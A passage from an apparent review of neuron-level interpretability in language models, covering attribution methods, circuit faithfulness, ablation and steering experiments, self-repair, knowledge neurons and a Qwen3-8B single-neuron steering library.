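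To test RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must predict who receives an object, as in "Then, Bob and Anna went to the park. Bob gave a ball to". They compared scores from RelP and attribution patching with the results of activation patching in eight models. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Each score was a sum over the entries of an output, so the test covers whole layers at each token, not individual neurons.

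On a public benchmark that also scores large components, Arora and colleagues found that RelP and a plain gradient method had the same average error, 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection. RelP's advantage therefore depends on the task and the units. The scores can also be learned by training. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested whether such a method could recover layer-18 neurons that earlier work had tied to particular tasks. The method did as well as integrated gradients or better with some optimizer settings, but no better than chance with another.

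### Faithfulness and completeness

A ranked list doesn't show how many of its neurons are needed. To find out, researchers keep the top k as a circuit, replace the activations of all the others with their averages, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. This gives a measure called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit kept) − m(all replaced)) / (m(full model) − m(all replaced))

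A second measure, completeness, comes from the reverse experiment, in which researchers replace only the circuit and leave everything else alone:

completeness = (m(circuit replaced) − m(all replaced)) / (m(full model) − m(all replaced))

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model and 0.2 when every neuron has its average activation. If keeping only the circuit gives 3.6, faithfulness is 3.4/3.8, or about 0.89. If replacing only the circuit's activations with their averages gives 0.5, completeness is 0.3/3.8, or about 0.08. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good, because it means little of the behavior survives without the circuit.

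Faithfulness and completeness are both needed because models often have backup routes. A circuit can be faithful even when other neurons could do the same job without it, and only the completeness score would show this.

### Neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used these measures to compare neurons with sparse autoencoder features in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a benchmark of four tasks in which the model has to match a verb to a singular or plural subject.

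| Type of sentence | Example | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Each example has a partner in which the relevant noun is singular instead of plural, or the reverse, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The target is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. For each task, the researchers calculated attribution scores on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. They counted the same neuron at two tokens as two units.

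The researchers first used integrated gradients with ten steps. Neuron circuits were about a hundred times smaller than equally good circuits built from feed-forward outputs, but SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons. When the researchers switched to RelP, the gap with the SAEs closed. About 200 neurons, fewer than one in 10,000 of the activations on a six-token prompt, were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

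The SAEs were not at an obvious disadvantage in this comparison, since their circuits could include the error term as an extra unit, which neuron circuits don't need. The results were similar without the contrasting prompts, with zeros in place of averages, and in two Gemma 2 models.

Earlier work had strongly favored SAEs. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated an older comparison on agreement in Pythia-70M, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. They too used RelP, so the attribution method alone can't explain the different result in Llama. Arora and colleagues' finding about feed-forward outputs suggests that the choice of unit explains much of the difference, though the models also differ in size and design.

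Arora and colleagues also looked at what the neurons in a 500-unit circuit respond to. At the subject and the preposition after it, the important neurons were mostly in middle layers, and several tracked a noun's grammatical number. One, L17/N4140+, fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last token, the important neurons were in late layers and mostly concerned the form of the coming verb. The automated descriptions often missed this. The description of the highest-scoring neuron is about occurrences of "it" and "may", but the passages with its strongest activations suggest that its positive pole responds to "it" as a singular pronoun and its negative pole to various Russian and Ukrainian nouns and pronouns.

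There is independent evidence that RelP finds neurons that matter for agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used it on Pythia-1B, an ungated model, but treated its rankings only as hypotheses to test by changing the neurons. They ended up with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they fire strongly on plurals. The head carries the information to the end of the phrase, where the other eight neurons act, some promoting the correct verb form and some opposing it.

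Giving this circuit the activations it has on the partner sentence moved the model's preference 83% of the way to the opposite verb form. Doing the same with every neuron in the layers and positions under study, about 6,000 times as many neurons, moved it 88% of the way. On sentences from Wikipedia, the circuit moved the preference 82% of the way, but it failed on a version of the template with an added adverb.

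Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they made judgment calls. They added a few neurons found with another method, which gave them 21 candidates, and then removed three that made little difference. They don't regard the circuit as the model's complete mechanism, since a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

### Comparison with transcoders on broader text

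Agreement is a narrow task with only two possible answers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with transcoder features on 30 varied passages, using the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that passes through the chosen units instead of through error terms. With the same number of active units per token, in the practical range of 10 to 100, transcoders from the Gemma Scope collection scored higher than neurons, but another family of transcoders did not. Learned features can therefore still account for more of a prediction than the same number of neurons, depending on how the features were trained.

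Many of the transcoder features were close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the circuit units for all but one of the transcoders they tested. In early layers, their share was never above a third. So in late layers, neuron circuits and transcoder circuits often contain the same units.

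In other cases, the learned features were clearer than individual neurons. When Gemma 3 4B predicted a translation of the Russian word for "red", the circuit included three neurons in layer 22 that also respond to unrelated things. The transcoder had features specific to red, each combining two to four neurons. This evidence comes from a single prompt, and the researchers treat it as preliminary.

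### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example of a neuron circuit concerns the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer it without writing out intermediate steps, a model would have to infer Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas. Researchers at Anthropic had already used learned features to find signs of these steps in their own models. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

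Their target was the sum of the five highest logits, and their baseline was zero. They kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the target. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many tokens. A baseline of zero tends to select such neurons because a constantly active neuron gets full credit each time.

This left 257 neurons. The researchers then read the neurons' descriptions, picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups.

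| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 |

Each group was tested by steering, which means multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fit their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

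Hand selection makes the explanation look cleaner than the evidence supports. The 23 neurons are only 9% of those that passed the threshold, and the researchers chose them for their descriptions, knowing which steps Anthropic had found. This was likely to produce neurons that fit the expected categories. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end in "un". The steering results do show that the groups influence the answer, but the researchers chose a separate multiplier for each group. A useful control would be to apply the same treatment to groups of the same size, drawn at random from the other 234 neurons, and measure how often the answer changes.

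A test of a single neuron is more convincing because it covers 50 questions about different cities. L23/N8079- has the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group, and its description is about the word "is" in references to state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on every question. In most cases, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. The neuron seems to have the same function across the dataset, which fits the idea that the model finds the state first and then its capital.

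The researchers also searched for neurons without relying on descriptions. They traced the model's answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For each digit, they calculated how often a neuron scored higher on a sum ending in that digit than on a sum ending in another. A value of 1 or 0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. Every digit had at least one neuron with a value above 0.9 or below 0.1. L28/N11237- reached 0.998 for sums ending in 2.

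As a check, the researchers repeated the search for properties that shouldn't matter in base-10 addition, such as the remainder after dividing by 3. The neurons' scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the digit neurons were not found merely by chance in a large search. No one would have found them from their descriptions. For example, the description of the neuron for answers that end in 7 is about years and US presidents, although its two examples are years that end in 7.

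### Edges between neurons

A list of neurons doesn't show how they work together. A circuit also needs edges, which measure how much one neuron contributes to another. Arora and colleagues calculate them in the same way as the attribution scores, except that the target is a later neuron's activation instead of a logit:

edge from s to t = aₛ × ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

They then convert this into a share of the final output:

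flow from s to t = (edge from s to t / aₜ) × score of t

Suppose neuron t has an activation of 3 and an attribution score of 0.8, and neuron s accounts for 1.5 of the 3. Half of t's activation comes from s, so the flow is half of 0.8, or 0.4.

An edge can stand for the direct effect of s on t or for its total effect, which includes routes through neurons in the layers between them. To get the direct effect, the program blocks the backward pass through those layers. On the agreement tasks, direct edges gave better circuits than total effects or integrated gradients. The top 1,000 neurons have up to 500,000 possible edges between them, and about 100,000 were needed to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. That is too many to read, and a drawing of a neuron circuit with a few dozen arrows leaves out most of the connections that make it work.

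Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked a more general question about these connections. Instead of tracing one output, they measured how many earlier components a neuron depends on across ordinary text. The residual stream is a sum, so a neuron's input value (before the nonlinearity) is also a sum, with one term for each earlier neuron and each entry of the attention layers. They rank these components by how much each term varies:

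relevance = (w · u)² × variance of c

Here w is the neuron's input weights, u is the earlier component's output vector, and c is that component's activation after normalization. A component ranks high if its output vector lines up with the neuron's input weights and its activation varies a lot. A component that is always equally active ranks low, because its average activation can replace the actual one. The method needs no training and no particular prompt.

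To test the ranking, the researchers kept the highest-ranked components, replaced the rest with their averages, and compared each neuron's new input value with the real one. They did this for every neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With 10% of the components, the two values were strongly correlated. Even with 5%, the new values distinguished active from inactive neurons in most layers with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. With a random 25%, the score was only about 0.7 to 0.86.

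They also applied the restrictions to all neurons at once, so errors could build up from layer to layer. Under moderate restrictions, the model predicted text nearly as well as before. The benefit of choosing components separately for each neuron faded at 5–10% of components in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and 15–25% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Qwen's neurons are gated, so the restriction affects both of their input values.

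A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL has roughly 380,000 earlier components, so 5% of them is still about 19,000. Many of these are inactive on any given token, and the results barely changed when Knittel and Pfister also ignored all but the strongest 5% of activations in each earlier layer. That would still leave on the order of a thousand active inputs. They note that a selection tailored to each input might be smaller. They also point out that their test shows the chosen components are enough to reproduce a neuron's activation, not that they are necessary, and that their largest model has only 1.5 billion parameters.

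### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Sorting 257 neurons by hand takes expert time and risks the selection problem seen in the Texas example. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the process by tracing a circuit with RelP, grouping the neurons that play similar roles, and having language models describe each group.

One method compares neurons' roles by giving each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt. The profile lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the top logits. It captures effects that activation records and the logit lens can miss.

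One test of how much this matters used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons from each layer back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In more than half of cases, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

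ADAG scores the similarity of two neurons in two steps. It first calculates the cosine between their input profiles and the cosine between their output profiles, counting negative values as zero. It then takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.3, the combined similarity is 0.45, lower than the ordinary average of 0.6. If the output similarity is zero, so is the combined similarity. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore have a combined similarity of zero. This matters for steering because their effects would partly cancel if they were in the same group. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the neurons by their combined similarity, averaged over prompts.

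With 64 groups on the state capitals questions, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% for a simpler method. The groups still overlap a good deal, scoring 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly groups are separated. A person also has to choose the number of groups.

Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on the hand-made groups from the Texas example. A language model and a human expert each described what activates a group and what the group does to the output. A simulator then tried to predict the attribution scores from each description, as in the explain-and-simulate procedure for single neurons. The model's descriptions of the inputs did about as well as the expert's, with an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78. Its descriptions of the outputs did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. However, the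 model's score was the best of 20 attempts. For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the model's descriptions and served as the simulator, which may have given descriptions in its own wording an advantage.

The automated version of the Texas circuit agrees with the hand-made one in its main steps. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group of neurons labeled "capital city first token" to zero changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%. Most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers when zeroed individually. These results are more convincing than the original circuit because nobody picked the neurons to fit an expected explanation, although the language models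 that wrote the labels may well have encountered that explanation in training.

ADAG can also trace behavior that nobody has mapped in advance. The researchers applied it to a prompt from a hurried user with five leftover pills, whom the model sometimes advises to take them all at once. They traced the model's responses to more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Without steering, 28% of replies to the original prompt gave harmful advice. Zeroing a group of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. Doubling a group of 23 neurons that responds to "ridiculous", a word the user applies to the model's earlier advice, raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%.

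## Testing an attribution by changing neurons

Attribution scores are estimates, so researchers test them by changing the neurons' activations and running the model again. They can change an activation in several ways, and each tests something different.

### Ways to change a neuron

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on "The capital of France is", 1 on "The capital of Italy is" and 2 on average, and each unit of activation raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.5. (These numbers are invented and ignore the later layers.)

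| Change | New activation | Change in the "Paris" logit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3.0 | What does the neuron's whole output contribute? |
| Mean ablation | 2 | −2.0 | What does its departure from its usual level contribute? |
| Resampling from the Italy prompt | 1 | −2.5 | How much of the difference between the two prompts does it carry? |
| Steering by a multiple of 2 | 12 | +3.0 | Would more of the same activity strengthen the answer? |
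| Adding 20 times the output vector | 6 (unchanged) | +10.0 | What does this direction do when someone forces it into the residual stream? |

The last two look similar but have different effects on other prompts. Where the neuron's activation is only 0.1, doubling it adds 0.05 to the logit, while adding 20 times the output vector still adds 10. The effect of multiplying an activation therefore depends on how strongly the neuron fires. Adding the output vector bypasses the neuron's input weights, so it tests a direction in the residual stream rather than the neuron that normally writes to it.

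The replacement value can greatly affect the result of an ablation. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. The intact model predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 48% with zeros, 50% with averages and 51% with each neuron's most common value. With activations from random or generated text, it fell to between 18% and 27%. They suggest that ablation both removes information the model needs and adds noise by giving later layers inputs they don't normally get. The ranking may not carry over to feed-forward neurons, because most attention neurons have activations centered on zero. It is also little evidence about resampling from a closely matched prompt, which changes activations much less.

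### Controls

A drop in performance after an ablation could come from the noise the ablation introduces. The usual control is to ablate random neurons, but their activations and output vectors should be about as large as those of the neurons being tested. Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given token, so ablating a random set may have no effect, and almost any active neuron will look important by comparison.

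Reversing the sign is a useful check on steering. If a neuron's output promotes "Paris", subtracting it should make "Paris" less likely. If adding and subtracting it both make the answer worse, the intervention may simply be damaging the model. Testing unrelated tasks also helps detect general damage. A neuron whose removal harms arithmetic, grammar and geography equally is a poor candidate for a geography neuron.

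The prompts also need to be chosen without regard to whether they show an effect. Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* maps which country Qwen3.5-4B names as the owner of various regions, and lets visitors turn 14 neurons up or down. Benson describes the page's ten example prompts as "Chosen to make the neuron's influence visible". Such prompts are fine for a demonstration, but they don't show how often the neuron changes an answer.

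### When other parts compensate

A neuron can matter even if removing it changes nothing, because other parts of the model often make up for its loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ran 1,209 factual prompts through a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with its total effect, which includes the reactions of later layers. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later layers partly compensated for the change. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit.

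Models also compensate when smaller parts are removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount repaired varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

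Some of the repair comes from the final normalization rather than from backup parts. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, and the normalization then scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to 30% of the repair. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, zero ablation caused this scaling-up in every case, mean ablation in 99% and resampling in 91%. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization fixed.

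Individual feed-forward neurons account for some of the remaining repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons like this often account for much of the repair in the last feed-forward layer, but that the neurons involved differ between prompts.

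In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the effect of changing feed-forward neurons in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving a single neuron in layer 18 the activation it had on the opposite statement cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53%. In the other three models, a pair of neurons accounted for 54% to 57% of the margin. These effects are very large for one or two neurons, perhaps because the task has only two answers.

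They then showed that ablations differ in strength as well as kind. If a is the neuron's activation on a statement, m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements in the pair, and v is the value a researcher substitutes, then

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its activations on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the activation of the opposite statement. Suppose its activation is 4 on a true statement and −2 on the false partner, so the midpoint is 1. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −1/3, which goes slightly past the midpoint. If the two activations are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which moves it twice as far past the midpoint as the false statement would. Zeroing the neuron on both pairs therefore applies very different doses, which makes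 the average of the results hard to interpret.

By measuring the dose, Ahmad and colleagues could also test whether later parts of the model switch on when a neuron's signal disappears. They examined 81 later units, mostly neurons and directions in attention heads whose outputs involve words about truth or falsity. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed roughly linearly with the dose for doses between −1 and 1. Of these, 52 opposed the signal. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, a neuron in layer 38 opposed the correct answer in the intact model, opposed it less as the signal weakened, and eventually supported it. The apparent response to losing the signal therefore seems to be a weakening of opposition that was already present. The result comes from one task and one token position, and the researchers chose units whose outputs were easy to interpret, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may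 not be typical.

A neuron can therefore have a small total effect even when its direct effect is large. It helps to measure both, and to ablate neurons in groups as well as individually.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues made the best-known attempt to tie neurons to particular facts. They had a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 ungated neurons each fill in blanks in sentences. Their data covered 27,738 facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, with about nine differently worded prompts for each.

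For every prompt, they scored each neuron by integrated gradients, with the probability of the correct answer as the target and zero as the baseline. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. To remove neurons that might respond to the wording rather than the fact, they then kept only those that met this threshold on most of the fact's prompts. They started with a cutoff of 70% and adjusted it until a fact had between two and five neurons on average.

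This left 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the last few layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts about different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues chose neurons in the same way but ranked them by activation. Zeroing those neurons lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%. This control rules out the possibility that changing any strongly active neurons would have had the same effect.

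These percentages are relative, so a 29% fall lowers a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the same answer may well remain the most probable.

The suppression result also depends partly on how the neurons were selected. Dai and colleagues used the version of integrated gradients that changes one neuron at a time, so a neuron's score equals the probability with the neuron minus the probability without it. They therefore selected neurons that lower the probability when set to zero, and then found that setting them to zero lowered the probability. Doubling is a better test because it goes outside the range used for scoring. Their test on new text from web searches is also better. In that test, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences containing both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin (with the answer masked), and 0.019 on sentences containing only the first half.

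Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors:

new output vector = old output vector − (old answer's embedding) + 8 × (new answer's embedding)

The experiment covered ten facts per relation, with edits to about four neurons for each fact. The new answer became the model's top answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when the same number of random neurons were edited. This difference does not establish that the chosen neurons store the facts, because the edit makes each neuron add a large push toward the new answer whenever it is active. The chosen neurons are active on the relevant prompts, while most random ones are not. A fairer comparison would edit other neurons that are equally active on those prompts.

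In its last experiment, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tries to erase a whole relation by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. It measures the effect by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the answers. Erasing "place of birth" raised perplexity by 107% on that relation and by 1% on other relations. For "work location", the figures were 141% and 10%. This is the paper's most persuasive evidence that the neurons are specific to a relation, because it includes the effect on other relations, but the experiment covers only four relations.

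### Do knowledge neurons contain knowledge?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences in which a word like "this" or "those" has to match a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". In BERT, the method found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural words "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every plural word and noun they tested.

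Setting the plural neuron to zero made words such as "several" and "various" less likely before plural nouns and most singular words more likely, so the neuron affects number. But it also affected "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun, though it can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron follows which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

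The effects were rarely big enough to change which of the two forms the model chose. Suppression overturned at most 5.2% of its correct choices. For facts, an earlier evaluation found that knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, a more successful editing method that changes a feed-forward layer's down-projection matrix instead of a few neurons. They used it to make GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". The edited model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", regularities in how words follow one another, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

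The Canada example is inconclusive, since a model could store a fact separately in each direction and still be said to know it. The toothache example is stronger evidence, because an edit that doesn't carry over to a synonym probably changed how the model responds to a particular word. A test that uses only the original wording wouldn't reveal this.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, raised a different problem: a successful edit may be poor evidence about where a fact was in the first place. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which has three steps:

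1. Add noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model loses the answer.
2. Copy the feed-forward outputs of a few adjacent layers from a normal run into the noisy one.
3. Measure how much of the answer's original probability comes back.

They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and found that edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

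One reason for the low correlation may be that ROME nearly always works. At every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, the average edit achieved at least 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. However, they got similar results with other editing methods, with paraphrased prompts, and when they tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance in edit success. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to another layer can override it.

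Their experiments concern whole layers, so they don't directly show that Dai and colleagues found the wrong neurons. But they weaken the argument from editing, because if one can rewrite a fact almost anywhere, a successful edit in one place doesn't distinguish that place from the others.

### A retest on GPT-2

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tried the knowledge-neuron method on the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. If the neurons stored facts, the highest-scoring ones should differ between facts about Paris and facts about Jupiter. Instead, eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. An average of 7.3 of the top 20, compared with 0.18 expected by chance, belonged to a set of 27 neurons that Balogh had already identified as having general roles, such as pushing the model toward function words like "the".

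Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 of the 20 prompts and clearly fell on only one. Balogh also copied the neurons' activations from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's, but this didn't transfer the fact in any of five attempts. The proposed explanation is that attention brings the answer into the residual stream and these neurons adjust the model's confidence in it, so they can strongly influence every factual answer without storing the facts themselves.

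The rise in probability is odd because a positive score means zeroing that neuron alone lowers the probability. It could happen if the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, or if the 20 neurons act differently when removed together. Either way, it shows why a high attribution score should be tested.

This result does not refute the original study. Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between facts about different relations in BERT, while Balogh found the opposite in GPT-2. BERT also uses text on both sides of the blank. Balogh leaves open whether the knowledge neurons in GPT-2 store facts, and the retest covers only one small model, one layer and a few prompts.

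The evidence supports the modest claim that a few neurons in BERT's late layers have a measurable and fairly selective influence on factual answers. There is little reason to think that those neurons contain a fact in the sense that removing them would erase it or that changing them would change it consistently.

### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

A neuron could pass every test on one kind of prompt and do something else on another. Naganna and colleagues checked this for arithmetic by giving Llama-3-8B the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, all with single-token answers.

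They searched for important neurons separately in each of the three formats, looking only at the last token and at layers from 16 on. Attribution patching gave 2,000 candidates per layer, which they ranked again by activation patching. The neurons that ranked highly in all three formats formed the shared set.

When they kept roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and replaced the other feed-forward neurons in those layers with averages, addition and subtraction worked nearly as well as in the full model. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. When they replaced only the shared neurons with averages, performance fell quickly. Random sets of the same size did much worse at preserving arithmetic and caused little harm when replaced. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact throughout, so the shared neurons are enough only for the late feed-forward part of the computation.

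Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With rankings cut off at about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% of failures when the activations came from word problems, but was less reliable when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost no failures.

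They interpret this as evidence that the formats share a circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the copied activations already contain the finished answer, since it becomes readable from the residual stream at about layer 19. Copying them would then fix the output even if the model computes the answer differently in each format.

Largely the same neurons mattered in each format, but their roles were less stable. Naganna and colleagues sorted the shared neurons into families by what they respond to, such as a range of results or the remainder after division by some number. A neuron can belong to several families. Only 30.6% of neurons had exactly the same classification in all three formats (53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication). On average, 64% of the families assigned to a neuron in at least one format applied in all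 three, which is well above chance. A description based on symbols alone would therefore often be incomplete for words or code.

### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, published in October 2026, contains the largest public collection of single-neuron interventions. It records the model's answers to "Who are you?" with each neuron pushed up and then down. Normally the model replies that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 cases (3.9%), it claimed to be something other than an AI, such as when it answered "I am a smallpox virus" with neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up.

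The push adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream after its layer:

new stream = old stream ± α × r × v / |v|

Here v is the output vector, |v| is its length, r is the median length of the residual stream at that layer, and α is the strength. The researchers first set α to 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they tried 1, then 0.75, then 0.5, and kept the coherent reply with the highest α.

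These are strong pushes. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the neuron's output vector has length 0.5. At a strength of 1.25, the added vector has length 125, equivalent to an activation of 250. If the neuron's activation peaks at 5 on real text, the push is 50 times as large as the largest vector the neuron itself adds. By contrast, Arora and colleagues only multiplied the "say a capital" neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2.

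The library's makers list other limits. They used a single prompt, so a neuron may have quite different effects on other prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted and labeled the replies, and no person has checked the labels. The results also depend on how the computer groups prompts into batches, which should make no difference but slightly changes how numbers are rounded. Under strong pushes, changing only the batch changes about a third of replies. The clear personas are more stable, and 536 of 580 reproduced when the makers reran them in three batch layouts.

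The 3.9% rate also lacks a baseline. Pushing random directions of the same length would provide one, by showing how often any disturbance this large makes the model take on a persona. If the rate were similar, the personas would be better evidence of how Qwen3-8B responds to large disturbances than of what its neurons do.

Even a perfectly reproducible persona wouldn't show what the neuron normally does. The smallpox neuron might fire on text about infectious diseases and make words about them more likely. If so, forcing it on after a question about identity could easily make a sentence that starts with "I am" end with a disease, even though the neuron has nothing to do with how the model represents itself. Forcing the neuron on could also have effects that it never has at ordinary strength, because later layers don't respond in proportion to large changes. Ahmad and colleagues found that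 the linear responses in their experiment leveled off once they pushed a neuron beyond its natural range.

The library is therefore more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. Testing whether neuron 271 contributes to the model's usual answer would require recording its activation on "Who are you?" without a push, replacing that activation with the neuron's average, and checking whether the reply changes.

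## Judging whether the neuron is a usable unit of explanation

Most interpretability tools use learned features or directions in the residual stream rather than individual neurons, as Shone and Dunlap point out. Researchers turned to these largely because single neurons seemed to make little sense. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that the field had given up on neurons too easily.

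In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) set out conditions for a useful unit. People must be able to say when it is active and how it affects later layers, and the two accounts should agree. The units together should also explain a large part of what the layer does. A feed-forward layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions plus any bias, so neurons automatically meet this last condition, and the dispute is over whether they meet the others.

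### Storing more features than dimensions

The main argument against neurons is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in tiny networks that squeeze a list of numbers, called features, into a narrower layer and then try to rebuild the list:

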